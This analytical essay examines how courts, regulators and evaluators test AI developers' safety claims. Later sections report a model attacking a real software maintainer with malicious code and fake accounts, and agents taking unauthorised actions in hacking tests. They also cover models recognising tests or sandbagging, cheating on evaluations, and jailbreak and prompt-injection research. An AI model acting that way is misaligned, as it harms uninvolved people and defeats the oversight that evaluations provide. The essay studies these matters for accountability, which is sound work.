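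The marketing that Florida quotes ranges from slogans to testable claims. OpenAI says that safety is "core to our mission", a statement of purpose that no test could refute. Altman promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". A court could easily call that puffery, though a user who followed the model's medical advice might fairly say that OpenAI intended people to believe it. OpenAI also claimed that its ChatGPT agent "notably surpasses human performance" on realistic data-science tasks, a factual claim that anyone with the tasks and some human volunteers could check.

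Florida's evidence does not always match the statement it disputes. To show that ChatGPT is unreliable, the state cites an international study in which AI chatbots, including ChatGPT, made errors in about 45 per cent of answers to questions about world events. That is a problem for a company that tells people to rely on its chatbot for research. But the figure covers several companies' products, and a chatbot could make mistakes about the news and still beat people at data analysis. The state also cites a review of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations that contained some wildly false claims. For these examples to show that ChatGPT is generally unreliable, the state would need to establish how common such answers are.

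Florida's more promising argument is that advertisements showing ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm or manage someone's health care omit that it can be wrong or make things up. OpenAI can reply that ChatGPT's screen warns users that it makes mistakes. A judge or jury would then have to decide whether a reasonable person who had seen both the advertisements and the warning would be misled, which they can do without any theory of AI safety.

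Promises about children may be the easiest to test. If OpenAI says that ChatGPT protects teenagers "by default", an investigator can open an account as a 14-year-old, change no settings and record what happens. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First Nation State Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of "falsely assuring users it was safe". Whether such a broad charge succeeds will probably depend on specific promises like the one about teenagers.

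In October, OpenAI responded to lawsuits by at least eight states by saying that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. No trial has yet tested Florida's allegations.

### Warnings as evidence

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. The four advocacy groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. They say that the developers' warnings are true, whereas Florida and California say that a developer's reassurances were false.

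The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". It also cites a 2025 estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a roughly 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". The most recent source is an amended registration statement for Anthropic's share offering, dated 10 November. According to the complaint, Anthropic wrote there that a catastrophic AI incident could do so much harm that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the risk. The groups bringing the complaint conclude that, unfortunately, the defendants "are not wrong".

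This lets outsiders use a developer's own words against it as admissions, but some admissions are stronger evidence than others. The complaint also quotes a February 2015 blog post in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. OpenAI did not announce its founding until that December, so it can argue that he was not speaking for a company that did not yet exist. Anthropic's registration statement is much better evidence of what a company now thinks, because securities law holds the company responsible for its contents. Even so, lawyers write the risk sections of such documents to cover remote possibilities, and saying that a company "may not be able to insure" against harm is weaker than saying that it will cause harm.

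Amodei's 25 per cent estimate is evidence that he takes the danger seriously, but it cannot establish that the figure is correct, and no single outcome could show that he was wrong. A judge might reasonably find that Anthropic knew of a grave risk, but would still need independent evidence of how large the risk is and whether halting development would reduce it.

The groups, which rely only on California's Unfair Competition Law, must also show that the companies' conduct breaks the law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists building self-improving AI and developing artificial general intelligence among the allegedly unlawful practices. No California statute bans either by name. Private plaintiffs under this law must also have lost money or property, though the Attorney General does not have to meet this requirement. The state's Supreme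 Court made it easier for advocacy groups to meet in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), when it held that an organisation can qualify by diverting staff time and other resources to counter the conduct it is suing over.

If the suit succeeded because of the quotations, executives would have another reason to stop giving frank warnings. That would be a loss to the public, which has learned much about these risks from the people creating them. Companies that sell shares would still have to disclose material risks to investors, so they would probably cut warnings from interviews more than from registration statements. By 13 November no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

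### Which safety claims have proved contestable

These cases have reached very different stages, and a lawsuit a state has just filed is much weaker evidence than a ruling. The table sorts the main kinds of statement by how far a challenge has gone. It includes the FTC's case against Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written text.

| Kind of statement | Example | Furthest stage so far |
|---|---|---|
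| A working product exists | An AI product that investors were told was functioning | Partial summary judgment in Delaware |
| A measured result | Workado's "98 percent accuracy" | FTC settlement, without an admission |
| A technical term that an outside body defines | "Level 4 autonomy" | Survived a motion to dismiss |
| A description of current practice | OpenAI's secure and monitored testing | California lawsuit, no ruling |
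| A rule in the developer's own framework | Safeguards for "high" cybersecurity risk | Public allegation, which OpenAI disputes |
| A belief about a product | GitLab's "we believe" | Dismissed |
| A general description or praise | "Fully driverless" | Dismissed |

None of the rulings in the table concerns a frontier developer's safety assessment, so nobody has yet shown in court that such an assessment contained a false statement. Judging by the other cases, statements about what a developer has done or measured are the easiest to contest. A judge can decide whether a test took place, a monitor was running or a safeguard was switched on without deciding how dangerous AI is.

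An overall conclusion such as "safe for general release" is the hardest kind of safety claim to show false, though it is the one most readers want to rely on. A critic can still challenge it by disputing the facts it implies. If the clinic regrets its purchase, its lawyer should ask whether the developer had tested the released version in long conversations before making the claim, and spend little time on the word "safe".

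## Can outsiders get the evidence behind a claim?

The developer's staff could answer the clinic's question in an afternoon by checking the test logs, but outsiders see much less. Suppose again that the system card reports 3 dangerous answers in 1,000 long conversations when the logs contain 30. Someone with only the system card could not discover the error. An evaluator working under contract, an independent researcher, a regulator and an injured user's lawyer each have some chance of finding it, but how much they depend on the developer's cooperation varies widely.

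### What a redacted report leaves out

California's SB 53 lets a developer redact parts of the documents it must publish where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. In the published version, the developer must describe the nature of the redactions and justify them, as far as those concerns permit. It must keep the unredacted information for five years.

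A developer might remove the details of a laboratory task on which its model helped novices, and cite public safety as the reason. Readers would then know roughly what is missing, and the Attorney General would know what to ask for. But nobody has to approve the redaction, and a reader who thinks it was unnecessary cannot sue under the act.

Developers may seldom need to redact anything, because the act requires only summaries of their risk assessments, and a developer can leave an unfavorable result out of a summary without any sign that it is missing. An omission that makes the summary misleading is illegal, but the law can be enforced only if someone discovers the omission. The record-keeping rule requires a developer that redacts a failure rate to keep the rate, but not the conversations from which it calculated the rate.

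### Access levels for outside evaluators

An evaluator under contract can test a model before release and may see some of the developer's own results. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels, AL1 to AL3. These levels cover only tests of what a model can do, while the assurance levels for audits concern a whole company.

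| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the developer tells it | Time | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the answers and written reasoning; use versions without safety training; switch filters off | The model's standing instructions, how well the safeguards perform, and assertions about internal test results | At least 20 business days | Obvious weaknesses and dangerous abilities |
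| AL2 | Also train the model further, see the probabilities behind its words, and see how the filters respond | Also how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 business days | A more reliable estimate of the worst the model can do, and how safeguards hold up under a targeted attack |
| AL3 | Also examine and alter the model's internal calculations, and test the filters separately | Also full test reports and transcripts, and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Hidden abilities that prompts miss, and whether the developer's reported results are right |

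At AL1, an evaluator could run a thousand conversations of its own, get about 30 dangerous answers and conclude that something is wrong with the claim on page forty. But it could not tell whether the developer had miscounted or used easier prompts. At AL3, it could read the developer's transcripts and count the dangerous answers itself.

The probabilities available at AL2 help evaluators estimate how likely rare failures are. If a model gives a particular dangerous reply once in 10,000 tries, an evaluator who asks the question 1,000 times has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it. An evaluator who can see the probability of each possible next word can estimate the chance of a specific short reply without waiting for it to appear. Training the model further can also bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed.

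The EU's code of practice provides for "appropriate" access for evaluators but doesn't specify what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues read it as requiring at least AL1, though they acknowledge that others may read it differently. They think developers can clearly provide AL2. AL3 is more speculative because, as they reported in January 2026, no outside evaluator had yet tried such deep access on a closed model.

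They also warn that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or rerun ones that failed. But during a longer evaluation, the developer may change the model and release a version that the evaluator never saw.

### What developers said they allowed

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, collected developers' own accounts of the access they gave outside evaluators to models released in 2025. The periods below are the longest any evaluator had access, so others may have had less time.

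| Developer and model | Longest access before release | Deepest access | Can evaluators publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Two to three weeks | A version without safety training or filters | With approval for tests before release; freely for independent tests of the released model |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Three to five weeks | Prompts and answers, with filters off | Not stated |
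| xAI, Grok-4 | More than five weeks | A version without safety training or filters | After company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not stated | A version without safety training or filters | Freely after release |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not stated | Pre-release versions | After company review and possible redaction |

Twenty business days is four weeks, so OpenAI's longest period fell short of AL1 and xAI's exceeded it. Charnock and colleagues fill one gap in the table by reporting that the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. None of the five developers mentioned letting evaluators train these models further, although some had allowed it for earlier models. The institute recorded no outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

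Publication terms matter as much as access. An evaluator who finds 30 failures before release may need the developer's permission to publicly correct its safety report. OpenAI had the final say on which excerpts from evaluators' reports went into its system cards, though it let evaluators check its summaries for accuracy. Google DeepMind's own staff rated the severity of its evaluators' findings and wrote the reports. It did not name the evaluators, so a hospital with doubts would not know whom to ask.

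It is reasonable for a developer to have some power to redact an evaluator's report, since the report may contain a working method for breaking a safeguard. But the developer doesn't need to be able to remove an embarrassing number. A contract could let it remove dangerous details within a fixed time while leaving the evaluator free to publish its conclusions and the failure rate.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

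Evaluators also depend on employees who can explain the evidence they are examining. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit evaluator, to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and METR published a detailed report in late August 2026. In October, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute partly about communications with METR. The three had been involved in the investigation, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

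OpenAI says an internal investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Chan (2026) in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. A spokesperson said the researchers had handled the information outside established company procedures, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

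The researchers give a different account. Korbak said that the company cited how he communicated with METR as the reason for firing him but gave no further details, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. They also said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

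OpenAI has not publicly specified what information the researchers mishandled, so outsiders cannot judge between these accounts. Both could be partly true, because an employee might break a rule on confidential files while giving an evaluator what it needs. Either way, their remaining colleagues have reason to consult a lawyer before answering an evaluator's questions. SB 53 would help them only to a limited extent, because it protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not reports to outside evaluators.

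### Researchers without a contract

An independent researcher can publish without anyone's permission and could, in principle, open an account and hold a thousand long conversations with the chatbot, but the terms of service may forbid it. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) summarises a review that found that none of seven leading developers' policies fully protected outside research. Companies' terms prohibited users from breaking the safeguards of systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, even to study threats to national security. Researchers who did so risked losing their accounts or facing legal action.

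The Stanford group proposes a "safe harbor", under which developers would promise not to punish research done in good faith. By March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter calling for one. The idea comes from cybersecurity, where many companies make such promises and, since 2022, the US Department of Justice has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith research. Changing copyright law probably wouldn't be enough. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for this kind of AI research, reasoning that the obstacles came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms.

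Such a promise could also protect people with worse motives, since someone caught extracting instructions for a weapon could claim to be a researcher. Developers could reduce this risk by protecting only people who report flaws to them promptly, leave other users' data alone and don't publish dangerous details. These conditions would exclude some honest critics who distrust the company, but they would be much better than a general ban.

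However, legal protection doesn't give a researcher access to the developer's records. If the researcher gets 30 dangerous answers, the developer can reply that the prompts were different or that it has since updated the model. The researcher could answer the second point by repeating the test on the original version, if the developer still offers it.

### California's subpoenas to OpenAI

A regulator can demand records without the developer's consent, but the developer may still resist. At the end of September 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents involving its models (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). According to Duball, the subpoena sought more detail about the security of OpenAI's models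 and the risks they pose. That week, OpenAI said it had notified 100 outside organisations of misaligned activity by its models.

When California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of misleading the public about its testing, he also accused it of thwarting his investigation. His complaint says that OpenAI had so far supplied published material, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages exchanged with outsiders. The messages allegedly described selected incidents only in general terms. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, also quotes the allegation that OpenAI withheld details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". By Bonta's account, he has OpenAI's total of more than 80 losses of control but not the records needed to understand it.

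Boone reports that OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office "to share information" and would continue to do so. This doesn't answer the specific charge, because it doesn't specify what OpenAI shared. Part of the gap may have an innocent explanation, since less than seven weeks passed between the subpoena announced in September and the lawsuit, and records of the attacks could expose weaknesses in other organisations' systems. Neither point would explain a refusal to describe the incidents confidentially to the state.

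If the state's description is right, OpenAI handed over what it told outsiders, but what its employees told each other is more useful evidence. Other states have explicitly asked for such internal material. A subpoena to OpenAI from the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) defines documents to include communications, and counts every draft or annotated copy that differs from another as a separate document. If an early draft of page forty reported 30 failures and the final version reported 3, a request for documents about that page would cover both.

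California's Attorney General can ask a court to enforce an investigative subpoena and, after suing, can also use discovery. In either case, OpenAI can object that a request is too broad or covers privileged advice. The European Commission has stronger formal powers because it can fine a provider for an incomplete answer.

### The crash data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

A private litigant can face a more basic difficulty when the company says it does not have the evidence. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

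Within minutes of the crash, the car uploaded a file of sensor data and video to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. Tesla said it could not find the file. In 2024, as the Washington Post later reported, the plaintiffs hired a hacker to examine a copy of the memory from the car's Autopilot computer. He recovered data showing that the upload had reached Tesla. Tesla then found the file on its servers. Its lawyers said the company had been clumsy but had not hidden the file on purpose.

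The plaintiffs used the data to argue that the car had detected what was in front of it but failed to brake or warn McGee. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee 67 per cent. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026.

Without the file, the plaintiffs would have had a much harder time showing what the car had detected. We can't know whether it decided the case, because the jury gave no reasons and had also heard about how Tesla marketed Autopilot. An injured chatbot user would be in a worse position. The chatbot runs on the developer's computers, so she has no wreck for a hacker to examine and may have only a transcript of her own conversation.

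### The Tumbler Ridge chat logs

Evidence that a litigant obtains may stay hidden from everyone else. In the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI and Sam Altman asked a federal court in California to keep under seal the ChatGPT logs of the shooter, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, who killed eight people. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of most of the logs (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026).

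Corley required OpenAI to show specific, compelling reasons for secrecy that outweighed the history of public access to court records and the public policies favouring disclosure. Federal courts in California generally apply this test to records closely connected with the merits of a case, and the party that wants secrecy has to meet it. Corley found that the defendants had not "met their burden". She called a blanket request particularly inappropriate because the press had already published many of the conversations.

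OpenAI had cited the Canadian police investigation, but the police had not asked for the logs to stay sealed. It had also cited British Columbia's privacy law, but nobody from the province had asserted a privacy interest in more than a month, and the provincial government, a plaintiff, opposed sealing. OpenAI also had not shown that the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications, applies to ChatGPT.

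Corley did accept narrow redactions that the plaintiffs had proposed, including for tactical advice and guidance on making explosives or other weapons. The parties have 14 days to agree on a proposal for filing those conversations under seal, and she set 8 December for the release of the rest. She refused the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, writing that how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems was a central issue in the cases.

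The order would help less with the dosing logs. The shooter's conversations reveal little about how OpenAI tests or builds its models. But a developer could call its test prompts and filter designs trade secrets, which courts accept as a compelling reason to seal records. The developer would still have to justify sealing specific records, and Corley's ruling suggests that a general appeal to confidentiality would fail.

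### Reasons for secrecy and ways around them

A developer's best reason for withholding records is security, because the records may show how to defeat its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who sees a model's word probabilities might work out details of its design, and that an evaluator who works for several developers could carry know-how from one to another.

They think developers can manage most of these risks. Evaluators can use a model through an interface without receiving a copy of it, with accounts that expire and a system that records every file they open. They can read the most sensitive documents in a supervised room at the developer's offices. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer, can let outsiders analyze data without seeing it, but they are still awkward to use because everyone involved has to be online at the same time. All of these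 measures take up skilled staff's time, which is hard to spare in the weeks before a release.

Courts usually handle confidential evidence with a protective order, which lets the other side see the material but limits who can read it and what they can do with it. The federal court in northern California publishes a model order for highly sensitive cases, under which experts inspect source code in a secured room on a computer without internet access. The injured user's expert could count the 30 failures under similar conditions without taking away any prompts. EU courts have similar powers under the Product Liability Directive.

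Protective orders seriously disadvantage people outside the case. The expert could not tell a hospital about the failures, and the next injured user's lawyer would have to ask for the logs again. A federal appeals court held in *Foltz v. State Farm* (2003) that judges should generally favour sharing such material with litigants in related cases. That rule does not help the hospital, which is only deciding whether to buy the chatbot.

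Privacy is a better reason for withholding users' conversations than for withholding a developer's tests, which often involve no real user. Even so, in the copyright case that the New York Times and others brought against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a second judge upheld the order in January 2026. Removing names only partly protects users, because their accounts of their illnesses or marriages can still identify them, so it matters who can read the conversations.

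Developers have the weakest case for trade secrecy when they withhold the figures behind a published conclusion. Competitors might profit from a developer's filter design or its best test prompts, but they would gain little from learning that it counted 30 failures instead of 3. An evaluator could check the count in the developer's offices and publish one sentence stating whether it matches page forty. The clinic would then learn what it most needs to know about that page, without the evaluator exposing any prompts, users or designs.

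## Are test results reliable enough to count as evidence?

Suppose an evaluator checks the logs and confirms that the testers held 1,000 long conversations and got 3 dangerous answers, as reported on page forty. A judge or a clinic still has to decide how much that proves, because the testers may have asked easy questions, or the chatbot may behave differently with patients than with testers.

US federal judges have a list of questions for deciding whether expert evidence is reliable enough to consider. It comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), in which two children with serious birth defects sued the maker of Bendectin, a drug their mothers had taken for morning sickness. More than 30 published studies had found no link between the drug and birth defects. The families' experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemistry and their own unpublished reanalysis of existing data. The lower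 courts excluded this evidence because scientists did not generally accept its methods.

The Supreme Court held that general acceptance was no longer essential. A judge should also ask whether the method can be tested and has been, how often it gives wrong answers, whether standards control its use, and whether other scientists have examined it. No single factor is decisive. The families lost again when their case was reconsidered under this approach.

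Judges now use these factors when they apply Rule 702 to expert testimony. Regulators and hospitals do not have to use them, but the factors are worth considering when judging any safety evaluation.

### Testability, standards, scrutiny and acceptance

Evaluations are fairly testable. If a developer reports 3 failures in 1,000 conversations, someone with the same model and prompts can repeat the test and get a comparable number. But developers have a good reason to keep prompts secret, since a model trained on published questions may learn the answers without becoming any safer. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) compromised in *Humanity's First Exam* by publishing 112 of their 544 questions and keeping the rest private, so critics can check about a fifth of the test.

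Standards for testing AI models are much weaker than those for testing cigarettes. The ISO method for cigarettes specifies exactly how a laboratory's machine must smoke, but no equivalent standard specifies how a tester should hold a conversation with an AI model about blood thinners. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that raising the limit on how much computing an AI agent may use changes its measured capability and how fast the whole field appears to advance. Two honest laboratories could therefore report different scores for the same model because of choices that look minor. An international network of government testers met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on best practice, and still listed open questions.

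Outside scrutiny is patchy, and few of the tests in system cards go through journal review. But even preparing for an outside check can expose mistakes. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins by its models, which it disclosed in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had relied on an AI-run search, which missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the gap while collecting files for METR, the non-profit evaluator, and the missing transcripts contained a fourth incident.

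As for general acceptance, few researchers would deny that a well-run test shows how often a model failed on the prompts used, but they do not generally agree that passing a set of tests shows a model is safe. General acceptance could matter most in California's state courts, where many of the families suing OpenAI have filed, because those courts continued to require it for new scientific techniques after *Daubert*. Lawyers could dispute whether an AI evaluation counts as such a technique.

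### What 300 clean trials prove

The remaining factor is the error rate, part of which is simple arithmetic. Suppose a developer holds 300 independent test conversations and gets no dangerous answers. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because the testers may have been lucky. If it were 1 per cent, each conversation would have a 99 per cent chance of going well, and the chance of all 300 going well would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. A higher failure rate would make that result even less likely, so statisticians call 1 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound. When no trial fails, a quick way to estimate this bound is to divide 3 by the number of trials.

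| Failure-free trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not a prediction of it. A chatbot that passes all 300 trials may fail far less often than 1 time in 100, but 300 trials are too few to show it. To claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure among them would raise the bound to about 1 in 6,300, and the developer would then need more than 47,000 trials in total, with no further failures, to support the claim.

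A challenger can use the same arithmetic to work out what results would contradict page forty. With 3 failures in 1,000, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.8 per cent. If a clinic ran its own 1,000 conversations, 30 failures would be far more than chance could explain, but 8 would not refute the developer, because two equally good tests would differ by that much, in that direction, about one time in nine.

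All of this assumes the trials are independent. If the 300 conversations were 10 questions reworded 30 times each, and the rewordings always succeeded or failed together, the developer would have only 10 independent trials, and the upper bound would be 26 per cent.

The calculation also applies only to conditions like those of the test, so a run of clean conversations in English gives no statistical bound for Spanish, or for a version the developer releases a month later.

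The calculation does not hold when users search for failures. If each attempt to get past a safeguard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, a program that tries 3,000 variations has a 95 per cent chance of finding one that works. Its owner can then post the wording online for others to reuse. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique that produces "universal jailbreaks" against the best-defended systems. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) discusses a Google DeepMind report on malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. The report found that testing a defence only with attacks not designed to beat it can create false confidence. For this kind of danger, readers learn little from a percentage and more from a statement of who attacked the system, for how long and with what help.

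### One correct answer and sixteen

Even for ordinary users, the failure rate depends on what counts as a success. *Humanity's First Exam* has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They form 136 families of four closely related questions. Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models, and the five best answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 86 per cent on a stricter score, the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each.

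Both descriptions of the models are fair, but a developer would naturally prefer to publish the first. If a model that is right 97 per cent of the time made its mistakes at random, it would get sixteen answers in a row right only about 61 per cent of the time. The real figure is much higher because the mistakes cluster in certain questions. Similarly, a chatbot with a low average failure rate on dosing may be reliable about most medicines but repeatedly wrong about one, in which case the average would understate the risk to patients who take that medicine.

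The exam does not test safety, and its figures do not describe everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from problems with visual perception. Individual volunteers got only about 91 per cent of the original questions right. The method would still suit a safety test well, because users seldom know whether they have phrased a question in the way that works.

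### From a low score to a conclusion

Suppose a model completes none of the steps for making a pathogen in a developer's test. It may lack the ability to help an attacker, as the developer would like to conclude. But it may also have run out of computing time, the testers may have prompted it poorly, or it may have recognised the test and held back, which researchers call sandbagging.

High scores can also be misleading. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability, so a model may sometimes score well without doing the task as intended.

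In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court said that a judge may exclude an expert's opinion if there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data. An electrician with lung cancer had blamed chemicals he worked with, and his experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice had received massive doses. A developer's expert would risk the same objection by concluding that a model cannot help an attacker just because it scored zero on a test.

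A published risk label can hide differences in the test results behind it. Samadi examines the persuasion rating in OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o. OpenAI rated the model's voice conversations as low risk, but the overall label was "Medium" because its written arguments "marginally" crossed into that category. That was the cautious choice, but someone who saw only the label would not know that it rested on one of two formats and a narrow margin. Samadi also notes that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's ability, since later testers may find better ways to elicit that ability and get a higher score.

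### Models that recognise a test

An accident at AISI in July 2026 produced unusually detailed evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. The institute was testing AI agents on a hacking challenge with internet access switched on. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, which used several models, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that the company's model Mythos 5 did so in 9 of 43 runs. That is 21 per cent, compared with 8 per cent across all the runs.

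In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted, according to AISI (2026). The model's written reasoning wrongly described the people it was targeting as simulated.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) presents AISI's analysis, published in October. The researchers put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved outsider. They also read the models' reasoning for signs that they recognised the simulation, and for the reasons they gave when they stopped short of delivering the code.

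| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Runs in which its reasoning stated that the results of its actions were fabricated | Main reason it gave for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% | Out of scope or harmful |
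| Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% | Practical obstacles |

Both models scored zero, but Opus 5.5's score is more reassuring. GPT-5.5's stated reasons for stopping were mostly practical obstacles, so it might attack if the obstacles were smaller. Opus 5.5's reasoning was mostly that an attack would be out of scope or harmful.

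A model may notice that its surroundings are simulated, or it may work out that the testers want to know whether it will misbehave. The test could overstate the danger if the model attacks because it has concluded that nobody real will suffer, or understate it if the model behaves well because it has recognised the test's purpose. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test (a test of whether it would keep to its instructions) in only 2 per cent of runs, but when the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it correctly identified such a test 45 per cent of the time. Anthropic's newer models recognised the purpose much more often and attacked much less.

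Järviniemi and colleagues therefore say they cannot be confident that better alignment explains the newer models' lower attack rates. If Anthropic offered the fall from 60 per cent to zero as proof that it had fixed the problem, an opponent could reasonably ask what the new model does when nothing suggests a test. But the opponent could not justifiably call the improvement fake, because the experiment cannot show that either.

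Bad results are more reliable evidence than good ones. AISI recommends that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. There is good reason to do so, since Mythos 5 produced the same reasoning in July while attacking a real person. A developer that dismissed a bad test result because "the model knew it wasn't real" would have to explain why the model would be right the next time it reached that conclusion.

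The researchers also compared what Mythos 5 did with what it said when they questioned it. They replayed the July run in a simulation and edited the model's notes, adding as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With enough of these edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When the researchers let it continue the task instead, it attacked in every run they observed. Even after they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the notes, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. An evaluation that only asks a model whether an action would be wrong is therefore poor evidence of what the model will do.

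Most of the evidence about whether the models recognised a test comes from their written reasoning, and the researchers acknowledge that it is unclear how to verify this. A model that recognised a test without writing that it had would count as unaware. All the scenarios were also hacking challenges, so the percentages may not carry over to a chatbot that gives medical advice.

### Answers graded by AI, and proposed Rule 707

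Developers often have another AI model grade the answers, because few can pay doctors to read thousands of long conversations. A bad grader could produce the error on page forty without anyone being dishonest. If 30 of the 1,000 conversations contained dangerous advice and the grader recognised only one in ten of them, it would report 3.

People can measure this kind of error by rereading a sample of the conversations that the grader passed. If doctors reread 100 chosen at random from the 997, they would have about a 94 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 27 it had missed. Kelly and colleagues used a Google model as their grader and had an Anthropic model re-examine the answers that the grader had marked wrong. The Anthropic model flagged only about 3 per cent of them as possibly right. That check is useful for an exam, but a safety test needs a check on the answers that the grader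 accepted.

US federal rule-makers have considered a rule that might cover AI grading. The first published version, reproduced in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, would have applied Rule 702's reliability requirements to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert, if a human witness giving the same opinion would have to meet them. It exempted basic scientific instruments, but many people still found the wording too broad. WLF (2026), a free-market legal foundation, pointed out that the wording, taken literally, would include a computer printout.

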